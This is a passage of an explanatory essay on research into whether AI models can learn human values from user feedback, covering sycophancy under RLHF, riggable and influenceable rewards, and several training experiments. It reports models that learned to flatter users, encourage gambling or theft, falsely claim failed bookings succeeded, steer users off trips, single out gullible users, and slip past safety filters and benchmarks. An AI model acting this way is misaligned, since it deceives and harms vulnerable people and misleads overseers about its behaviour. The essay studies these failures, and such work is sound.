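√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n.

With 100 ratings of each review, the standard error of the gap is 0.07, so the gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors. The learner should still be unsure, since chance would put candour ahead about 7% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, the gap is about 14 standard errors, so chance hardly matters and the learner is almost certain that flattery is better. More ratings of the same kind cannot correct this, because they also measure approval in the moment.

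Suppose the assistant also asks for a rating a month later, when 40% of users who received a flattering review still approve of it, compared with 70% of those who received a candid one. With 100 late ratings of each kind of review, the candid reviews lead by about 4.5 standard errors. These 200 ratings are more useful than the 20,000 early ones because they measure something closer to what users want.

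However, the learner has to treat the late ratings as a separate and better signal. If it pools them with the early ones, flattery still scores higher than candour, by 59.8% to 50.2%. If it instead takes a weighted average of the early and late approval rates, candour scores higher once the late rate has more than a quarter of the weight. The ratings can't determine what the weight should be, so someone has to decide that a person's view after a month counts for more than her view after a minute. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Late ratings may also be hard to collect, since founders whose companies have failed may have stopped using the assistant.

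In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid waiting for real outcomes. Like Silver and Sutton, they object to ratings given before the outcome is known. They add that the system's answer can influence what raters expect, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making a customer too optimistic. In their method, a second model simulates what happens after the customer's decision, and the rater sees the result before rating the chatbot. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

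To test this, they trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model playing the customer, one with the simulated outcomes and one without. Then 200 people shopped with one or the other. Both groups were about equally satisfied at first, giving the ordinary assistant 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight-trained one 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ordinary assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight-trained one's was 3.71. Regret, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 64% with the ordinary assistant and 23% with the hindsight-trained one.

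This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters. But the experimenters had told each shopper what to want, such as a television with 8K resolution, so the hindsight-trained assistant did better by being truthful about products rather than by discovering anyone's values. Simulating whether a television has 8K resolution is also easier than simulating whether customers will come to a new company.

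### When optimisation magnifies a tilt

A learner that wrongly believes flattery to be 10 points more popular might be expected to flatter slightly too often. Training can turn the error into something much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of RLHF. They assume that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, and that training finds the exact optimum, which balances high reward against staying close to the original model. The trained model then gives reply y with probability proportional to

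π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where π_base(y) is the original model's probability, r(y) is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes.

For the business plan, we can take the reward to be the log-odds of approval, which is about 0.41 for the flattering review and 0 for the candid one. Suppose the original model flatters half the time. The trained model then flatters 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

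Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. If A is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, training makes agreement more common on a given prompt exactly when

Cov(A, e^(βr)) > 0

among the original model's own replies. In other words, e^(βr) must be higher on average for replies that agree. When β is small, it is enough to compare average rewards. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can reverse the result. The effect also depends on how undecided the original model is. If it almost always corrects the user, training has few agreeing replies to favour.

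The tilt in the reward comes from raters and depends on their average log-odds of picking an agreeing reply over a correcting one. A majority preference for agreement is not enough to tilt the reward towards it. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is especially bad. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward model favours correction overall, because the raters' strong objection to the worst flattery outweighs their mild preference for agreement in the other pairs.

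To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common as the number of answers grew. On the rest, it made agreement rarer, so optimisation reduced sycophancy on most of the questions. These questions had known answers, though, and a reward model may be worse at recognising a sound business plan.

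Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies whenever the user's belief is false:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting replies. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, this gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. In the business-plan example the penalty is about 0.41, which cancels the advantage of flattery exactly. The assistant then flatters half the time, as it did before training, so the correction prevents training from making things worse without producing candour. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under training may learn to get round an imperfect detector. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal.

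They also conjecture that if raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Developers can hire independent raters before release, but a system that learns live from its users' thumbs-up ratings is always rated by the person it may be flattering.

### Preferences that the system can change

In all these models, what the person wants stays the same while the system learns. But a system that acts while it learns may be able to affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings an easy reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns something by asking either of them. But if the child knows that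 the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call the first process "uninfluenceable" and the second "riggable". An assistant that can decide when to request a rating has a riggable learning process, since it can ask right after the praise or wait a month. They show that a riggable learner may even accept a lower score by every standard it is considering in order to end up with the standard easiest to meet.

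The assistant might also change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. The first time the assistant shows him conspiracy material, he gives it a score of −100, but the material changes him, and he gives it +100 each time after that. Showing him the material three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 0, so an assistant that maximises the total of these scores will convert him.

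Using his judgement at some other time does not remove the problem:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | The later approval outweighs his initial objection |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step | His earlier objection counts for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |

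Carroll and colleagues think RLHF most resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The rating a month later has the same problem. If the assistant spends that month telling the founder that real entrepreneurs never worry about what they might lose, she may still approve of the flattering review after her savings have gone. Hindsight corrects her false expectations about the company, but it doesn't show whether the assistant should have changed her values. In later training experiments, some models learned to manipulate users, but how far people's values actually shift is a separate empirical question.

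Making the system more short-sighted gives only partial protection. A system that considers one step at a time will not plan Bob's conversion, but it may still choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. A system that looks further ahead would account for that loss, but slower kinds of influence would also become worthwhile.

Developers also cannot forbid all influence, since people go to teachers and therapists to change. A reluctant pupil who comes to love music could have the same numbers as Bob. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious objective lets a system act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. Such a system would do nothing in Bob's case, which seems right, but for the same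 reason it would not teach the pupil.

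## Experiments in which interaction brought models closer to what people want

The ratings in the last section were hard to learn from partly because a rating contains little information. When a user writes "shorter, and without the jargon", a model can also learn what was wrong with its answer. Two recent training methods use such replies, and both made models better at giving people what they ask for. A few smaller studies have looked more directly at values.

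### Revising an answer after a complaint

Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used a language model to classify users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% were retries with feedback, as when a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay wrote back "i said 2000 + word". Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, since satisfied users often leave without replying.

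Requests for something better outnumber praise by about twenty to one. A system that learns from these requests has fewer chances to learn that flattery gets approval. But it learns nothing from a founder who enjoys a flattering review of her business plan, because she has no reason to ask for another.

Jin and colleagues, who work at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. Its first version works like this:

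1. From each user's past messages, a model writes a summary of up to five points about how that user likes to be answered.
2. When a user retries with feedback, the model revises its previous answer accordingly.
3. A reward model scores both answers. The researchers discard the revision if it scores below the original, and they also remove pairs that look low in quality.
4. Training makes the revision more likely and the original less likely, given the conversation and the summary.

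The last step increases the average of

log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where y⁺ is the revision, y⁻ is the original, π is an answer's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the same curve that describes raters' choices in RLHF, and β controls how sharply the model learns the preference. If training doubles the revision's probability and halves the original's, the part in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.4.

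The second version is for requests that nobody followed up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using the user's summary, and training favours the best over the worst. No person reacts to these answers, so the scores are only predictions, based on the summary, of what the user would like. A note that the founder likes encouragement could therefore raise the score of a flattering review.

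Both versions started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. To test them, the researchers held back the latest conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier history and judged whether the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original one was better. The table shows how often the new model won, along with its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses general requests not tied to a particular user.

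| Training | Better overall | Better suited to the user | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 38.2% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 52.5% | 34.7% |
| Revisions guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without user summaries | 47.9% | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with user summaries | 51.3% | 61.0% | 77.9% |

Revisions guided by user feedback raised the overall score by about 20 points, but the score also rose by nearly 14 points when the model rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback. The remaining 6 points are a better estimate of the feedback's effect. On AlpacaEval, the feedback added half a point, which is unsurprising if most feedback concerns what one person wanted on one occasion.

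The feedback also seems to have taught the model to use information about a person. The best evidence for this in the experiment comes from giving the models a user's summary at test time. The summary hardly changed how well the untrained Llama's answers suited that user (38.2% to 39.8%). With it, the model trained on guided revisions rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, while the one trained without the feedback rose only to 54.6%.

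However, almost all of the improvement depended on the filtering in step 3. In a separate comparison, guided revisions gained 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues explain that some users give harmful feedback, contradict their earlier requests, or want things that most people would not. But a reward model learns mostly from other people's preferences, so the filter may also remove good feedback from people with unusual priorities, who stand to gain most from a system that adapts to them. Variety among users also helped, as training on data from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount from ten.

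Ten human judges also preferred the two trained models to the original Llama, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. But they were judging replies to other people's requests, so they could not tell whether a reply was what the user had wanted.

### Learning from hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do not use a reward model. They observe that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's complaint. Their method, self-distillation, trains the model to answer the original request as it would after seeing the complaint.

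Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ of the answer, the method calculates

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

The same model supplies both probabilities, but for the upper one it also reads the user's next message, with a note that the message comes from the future and should guide the answer. Training encourages tokens that become more likely in hindsight and discourages those that become less likely, for which Aᵢ is negative.

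In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.8 before the complaint and 0.1 after it. Its log-ratio is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the comma much less likely and the answer tends to stop after "YES". If "YES" itself went from 0.90 to 0.95, its log-ratio would be only about 0.05. The method can thus correct one part of an answer and leave the rest alone, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole answer.

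When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values. The values were close to zero throughout when the user changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, which is useful because many real follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions. Its scores on knowledge, creative writing, mathematics and coding also rose slightly. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, it still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

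These gains are small, but a control experiment makes it more likely that they came from the users' messages. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers from the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 46.1%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. They make two assumptions, which they call clearly idealised. The first is that a user is more likely to send a follow-up the more it benefits her. Formally, her probability of sending o after answer y is proportional to p(o | x) × e^(r(x,y,o)), where r is her reward and p(o | x) is how likely the message would be if her reward played no part. The second is that the model revises its answer as an ideal reasoner would, using Bayes' rule. The log-ratio for a whole answer is then log[p(o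 | x, y)/p(o | x)], and averaging it over her possible follow-ups gives

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is her average reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of her follow-ups add up to 1. They interpret this as the method implicitly maximising the user's reward.

But Z also depends on the answer, so it can cancel the reward. Suppose that a candid review is worth 5 more to the founder than a flattering one, whatever she writes next. She would then be equally likely to send any given message after either review, so the two averages would be the same and the method would not favour candour. Even under these assumptions, the method learns only about benefits that affect what users write. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because the first assumption is itself a stipulation about how her behaviour relates to her values.

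### Whose answers the users were reacting to

Both of these main experiments used recorded conversations between WildChat users and ChatGPT, not conversations with the models being trained. Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama rewrite ChatGPT's answers, so a user might complain about a fault that Llama's version didn't have. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models directly on ChatGPT's answers and the users' reactions to them.

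Both groups therefore trained something like the second copy in the fair comparison, which learns from records of another system's conversations. The results are good evidence that people's reactions contain useful information and that a model can use it second-hand, but they are not evidence that a model needs to interact for itself. Jin and colleagues believe that a system that kept learning from its own users would bring "major gains" over training on their fixed data, but they did not test this.

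Kleine Buening and colleagues did train models on reactions to their own answers, in a smaller experiment with simulated users. Qwen3-4B summarised texts for a language model playing someone who likes short, casual, beginner-friendly writing. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

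This experiment shows that a model can adapt quickly to clear and consistent complaints about style. The judge had instructions to consider only things like tone, formatting and length, and to ignore whether an answer was correct. One of the three preferences was for less "filler praise and sycophancy", but it concerned openings such as "Good question" and closings such as "I hope this helps!" An assistant that learned it could drop "Great plan!" from the top of its review and still recommend that the founder resign. The fast reversal also has a drawback, because a user who disliked candour could presumably train it away just as fast.

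A few hundred exchanges are also too few to show much about what happens over months. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small models for up to a simulated year, mainly on online shopping tasks, and trained them every night on that day's apparent successes. Across 97 two-week runs, those in which more of these apparent successes were actually failures tended to end worse (a correlation of −0.81). In the best version that relied on users' reactions, a separate model first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of this version's five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes. By day 60, it did no better than a model that judged its own work, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce.

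In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the cases it passed on as successes were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Kongsilp points out that a model can't learn anything from a user's reaction that the user didn't know. The founder is in the same position on the day of the review, since she doesn't know whether customers will come.

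### Reading a person's values from conversation

People can easily complain about a chatbot's style, but they seldom tell it that it has underestimated how much they value tradition. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a chatbot that acted as a friend, sending it 159 messages each on average. A language model then read each person's messages in context, without being trained on them, and filled in a 57-question survey covering 19 values on their behalf.

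The model gave the person's exact answer 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. These figures overstate how well it distinguished between individuals. For the value of developing one's own ideas, 75% of the model's answers were within a point, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most participants presumably rated that value highly, so the model could come close by giving the answer young people usually give. The same measure reached 0.48 for humility, which suggests that the model had learned something about individuals there.

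Some of the model's mistakes came from reading too much into thin evidence. It inferred that one participant did not care about being wealthy partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It gave another a low score for valuing a secure country because the subject had never come up. He had scored himself 5 out of 6, but after reading the explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model may have detected something he had missed. But its fluent explanation may instead have talked him out of his own view, in which case his agreement is not evidence that the model was right.

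Asking people directly worked almost as well as a month of chat. When a model answered personal questions on the participants' behalf, they rated its answers 4.83 out of 6 for resemblance to themselves if it had read their conversations, and 4.62 if it had only their scores from a survey that took about 20 minutes. Some of this small difference may be because the conversations let the model copy a person's way of writing. At the end, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI can understand human values, although 15 had preferred the chart of values from their own survey answers to the model's chart. Yun and colleagues say they studied how people perceive such systems, not how accurate the systems are.

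### Learning values from few examples

An assistant that learns a person's values by trial and error may do harm while it learns. It would do less harm if a mild rebuke for stealing candy also taught it not to steal money. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) studied what makes this kind of generalisation possible. They described 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or giving a customer the table they had reserved. People scored each action from 0 to 100 for morality and for nine other properties, including fairness, honesty and compassion. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose among ten actions and received roughly the average human score as its reward.

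The program predicted similar scores for similar actions, using a fixed table of how alike the actions were. Wynn and colleagues varied the source of this table. While learning, the program chose an immoral action (one with a score below 50) about 38 times in 1,000 when the table came from human judgements, and 594 times when it was based only on the length of each action's description. When tested on actions for which it had never received a score, it chose immoral ones about 18 times in 1,000 with the human table and 438 times with the length-based one.

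The feedback followed the same rules in both cases, so the difference came from what the program started with. Tables of similarities from language models gave results between these extremes, and those closer to human judgements generally led to better choices. This suggests that a system that understands well which actions resemble each other needs much less correction. But the program was learning the average opinion of about 20 Americans, not one person's values. Human-like similarities helped with new actions on every property except difficulty, probably because people differ so much in what they find hard.

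Wynn and colleagues also gave the task to nine chatbots, showing them the scores of their earlier choices. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so they had almost nothing left to learn. The researchers attribute this to the chatbots' earlier training on human preferences.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether a system could learn a value just by watching people. In an online cooking game, 190 White and 110 Latino players in the United States could either cook soup for points or spend time passing onions to a partner with a less convenient kitchen. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players 0.14. The standard deviations within the groups, 0.28 and 0.21 respectively, were much larger than the difference between their averages.

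The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would explain each group's play. The program that had learned from Latino players placed a higher value on sharing, and still did so in six new kitchen layouts. It also gave away more money in a separate task about donating savings. However, the researchers had manually matched onions in the first task to money in the second, and they did not test whether the two groups of players would donate differently themselves. Being helped for a round also roughly doubled how much players shared, so the program may have learned a response to circumstances as much as a lasting cultural value.

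The program learned how much weight to give to sharing without taking part in any exchange with the players. But its designers had already listed the features of the game that could matter, so it did not have to discover that people might care about sharing.

### Adding knowledge or selecting it

In most of these experiments, the learner already had the relevant ideas, and people's behaviour indicated which to use. Self-distillation is the clearest case. The complaint about water would not change the model's probabilities if the model could not already interpret the word "only". Training then makes the model use that ability without a reminder. Similarly, in an experiment by Jin and colleagues, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in a piece of mathematics without correcting it, and the model wrote the corrections itself. Training on these corrections raised its average score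 on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

These results suggest that interaction mostly selects from what a model learned in pretraining. If so, self-distillation should work badly for a model that cannot understand complaints. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes this criticism. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that weaker models gained less, but in their own results Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, more than three times as much as the larger Qwen3-8B, although the smaller model got worse at mathematics and coding.

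Researchers also disagree about whether post-training in general teaches a model new abilities or draws out those it already has. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes post-training as drawing out and amplifying useful behaviour already in the base model, but denies that this makes the effects superficial. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning mostly increased how often a base model gave good answers it could already produce. It also proves that, in the worst case, going significantly beyond the base model can take an exponentially large number of rewards. However, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning taught a base model to combine skills that it had but could not combine before. The new combinations carried over to other tasks.

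Combining skills might matter for values as well. A base model can write kind messages and harsh criticism of a business plan, but it may not be able to tell someone kindly that she shouldn't resign. It might learn how to do that from people's reactions.

Interaction does give the model facts about particular people, such as this user's wish for a one-word answer. The claim about selection is that the model can already understand such facts when given them.

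*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to test the claim. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour the model could already produce more reliable, and creates one if it expands the range of behaviour the model can produce. In the summarising experiment, the trained model sometimes did better than a copy of the original that had the user's full profile in its prompt. This could be evidence of creation, but the untrained copy may have understood the profile and followed it inconsistently, in which case training would only have improved reliability.

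A stronger test would use a value that the model could not have read about. Volunteers could live for some months by a new convention, perhaps about what their AI assistants may reveal to each other, until they agreed on hard cases that nobody had written down. Before any training, an experimenter would explain the convention to the model in several ways, with examples, and collect a thousand answers to each of a set of new cases. If the model did no better than chance, but judged further new cases correctly after training on the volunteers' reactions, interaction would have given it an understanding it lacked. If a good explanation worked as well as the training, the model would have learned from the reactions which convention the volunteers followed, but it could have understood the convention without them.

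## Experiments in which feedback taught the wrong lesson

Most of the models in those experiments learned from reactions to another system's answers. A model that learns from reactions to its own answers can also produce a new kind of answer that pleases someone, and learn to give it more often. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such a model would learn if bad advice pleased some of its users.

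### Users who are easy to please

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. No real people took part. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. If P(k) is the probability it gave to a rating of k, the reply's score was

1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the process.

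They call feedback "gameable" if a system can get users to give it by harmful means. To simulate it, they told the model playing the user what that user wanted to hear. They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What led to high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
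| Booking tickets | No mention of errors, although the booking tool kept failing | Say that the booking had worked, ignore the failure, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about a risky activity | Having tried the activity, which the simulation made enjoyable | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did anything harmful, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

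Most people who tell a therapist about their gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble, so in a further experiment only a minority of the therapy users rewarded encouragement. The rest preferred good advice. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while treating almost everyone else appropriately. It could identify them from notes about each user, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent.

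The model learned to treat users differently even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one variation, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to people who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This model used information about each user, as Jin and colleagues wanted theirs to, but it learned from worse feedback.

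Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. Real booking tools do not fail every time, and risky activities often go badly. The booking assistant's instructions also stated that users would not learn of an error unless the assistant told them, which comes close to suggesting the lie. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if a few people give gameable feedback, but does not measure how many people do.

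*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

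About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a sixth of the 2% in the therapy experiment. A service with many millions of users would still produce plenty of these conversations for a model to learn from. Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer to an assistant. Their data support the assumption that users approve of some harmful replies. But they did not train a model on these ratings, so the data don't support the prediction about how such training would change a model.

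### Why the safeguards leaked

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original model, even without the safety examples. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

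Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This seems promising because an outsider can see that a therapist should not encourage theft, even if the client is happy. The filter often helped but had two weaknesses.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained. Among those, the slightly more encouraging replies presumably still got higher ratings, so training kept pushing the model in the same direction. In the other two settings, the filter missed subtler steering. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter missed this even though it could see the failed booking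 and was told that the user couldn't see it.

### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp's experiments measure success at tasks such as buying the right shoes, not how well a model grasps anyone's values. But they ran long enough to show how a few bad lessons affect later ones. Each of the 127 simulated "lives" started with a small Qwen3 model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a judge selected which attempts it should learn to repeat. The nightly training changed only the adapter.

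The experiments differed mainly in the judge. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new shopping tasks after two weeks. The models started at about 13.

| Judge | What it went by | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| User's verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own record of the attempt | 27.0 |
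| The model itself, with the user's words | Its own record and the user's comment | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | – | 14.2 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | The user's words and next move | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | The same, with more realistic users | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | The same, but it first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict | 45.1 |

Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined. Kongsilp followed five such models, which also received the user's comments, for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes ended the year at 61.

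Two of the second reader's five lives reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and stayed there, for an overall average of 22.5. In one of those three, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave the attempt the highest possible score.

One such mistake did so much damage because the models had little else to learn from. A life with a separate reader picked up at most six lessons on its first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training. The shopping models mainly had to learn to finish a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks at the start, and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes. Models that had collapsed bought something in only 4%. They had learned to give up, which led to more failures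 and more polite thanks. At least 96% of what the three collapsed lives learned came from failed attempts.

The correlation of −0.81 between failed lessons and final scores is hard to interpret, because failed lessons lower performance, but a model that has already collapsed also has only failures to learn from. Kongsilp considers the first night better evidence, because all the models were about equally good then. Of 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

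A better reader may not solve the problem. Qwen3-32B, the much larger model that taught the third reader, misread about half of the politely unhappy comments and half of the sarcastic ones in its practice material as approval, although it had written those comments itself. The third reader avoided most such mistakes, but one of its five lives still collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye.

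Even a perfect reader of the feedback would have failed on the customer-service tasks, because customers could not see the database in which the model changed their bookings and orders. One customer asked the model to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it, although it had not done so. The models failed at most of their tasks, which helps explain why 80% of their lessons were failures.

Before any training, the reader detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. This may be partly because some successes required refusing what the customer wanted. In those cases, as with the founder's business plan, the right answer was unwelcome.

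After a month of learning from customers, the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Its score also fell when it learned from true outcomes, but only to 13%. In that case, about three-quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, and it got better at those but much worse at telephone support, which it never practised. With three runs in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference on airline tasks is clearer. The models that learned from customers completed 2% of them, and those that learned from true outcomes completed 35%.

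### Two audiences and two models

Feedback can also teach models the wrong lesson when every user reports honestly and can see the whole answer. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people with different politics use different models and each model learns from its own users. It relies on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when the experimenters paid for accurate answers.

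To test the effect on models, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one with an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other with the reverse. The audiences' preferences came from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. The researchers then compared the two copies on 160 new survey questions where the parties differ strongly.

The copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 41% of these questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. The researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison, so some of this could be random variation. But in all five repetitions with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more. With Qwen, the difference persisted in whole subject areas left out of training, such as foreign policy. The other two models showed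 this less consistently.

The simulated feedback was more one-sided than real opinion because each simulated user preferred whichever available answer had the most support in their party. If 55% of Democrats supported an answer, every simulated Democrat preferred it, and the views of the other 45% had no influence. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a deliberately strong test, not an estimate of what happens in today's products.

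They then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Users and models have positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A user at x chooses a model at z with probability proportional to

e^(−α|x − z|),

where α measures how much political fit matters. With α = 4, which is near the top of the range that Törnberg and colleagues consider plausible, and just two models at −0.05 and 0.05, a user at 0.4 would choose the right-hand one about 60% of the time. After each round, every model moves to

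z + η(f − z) − λz,

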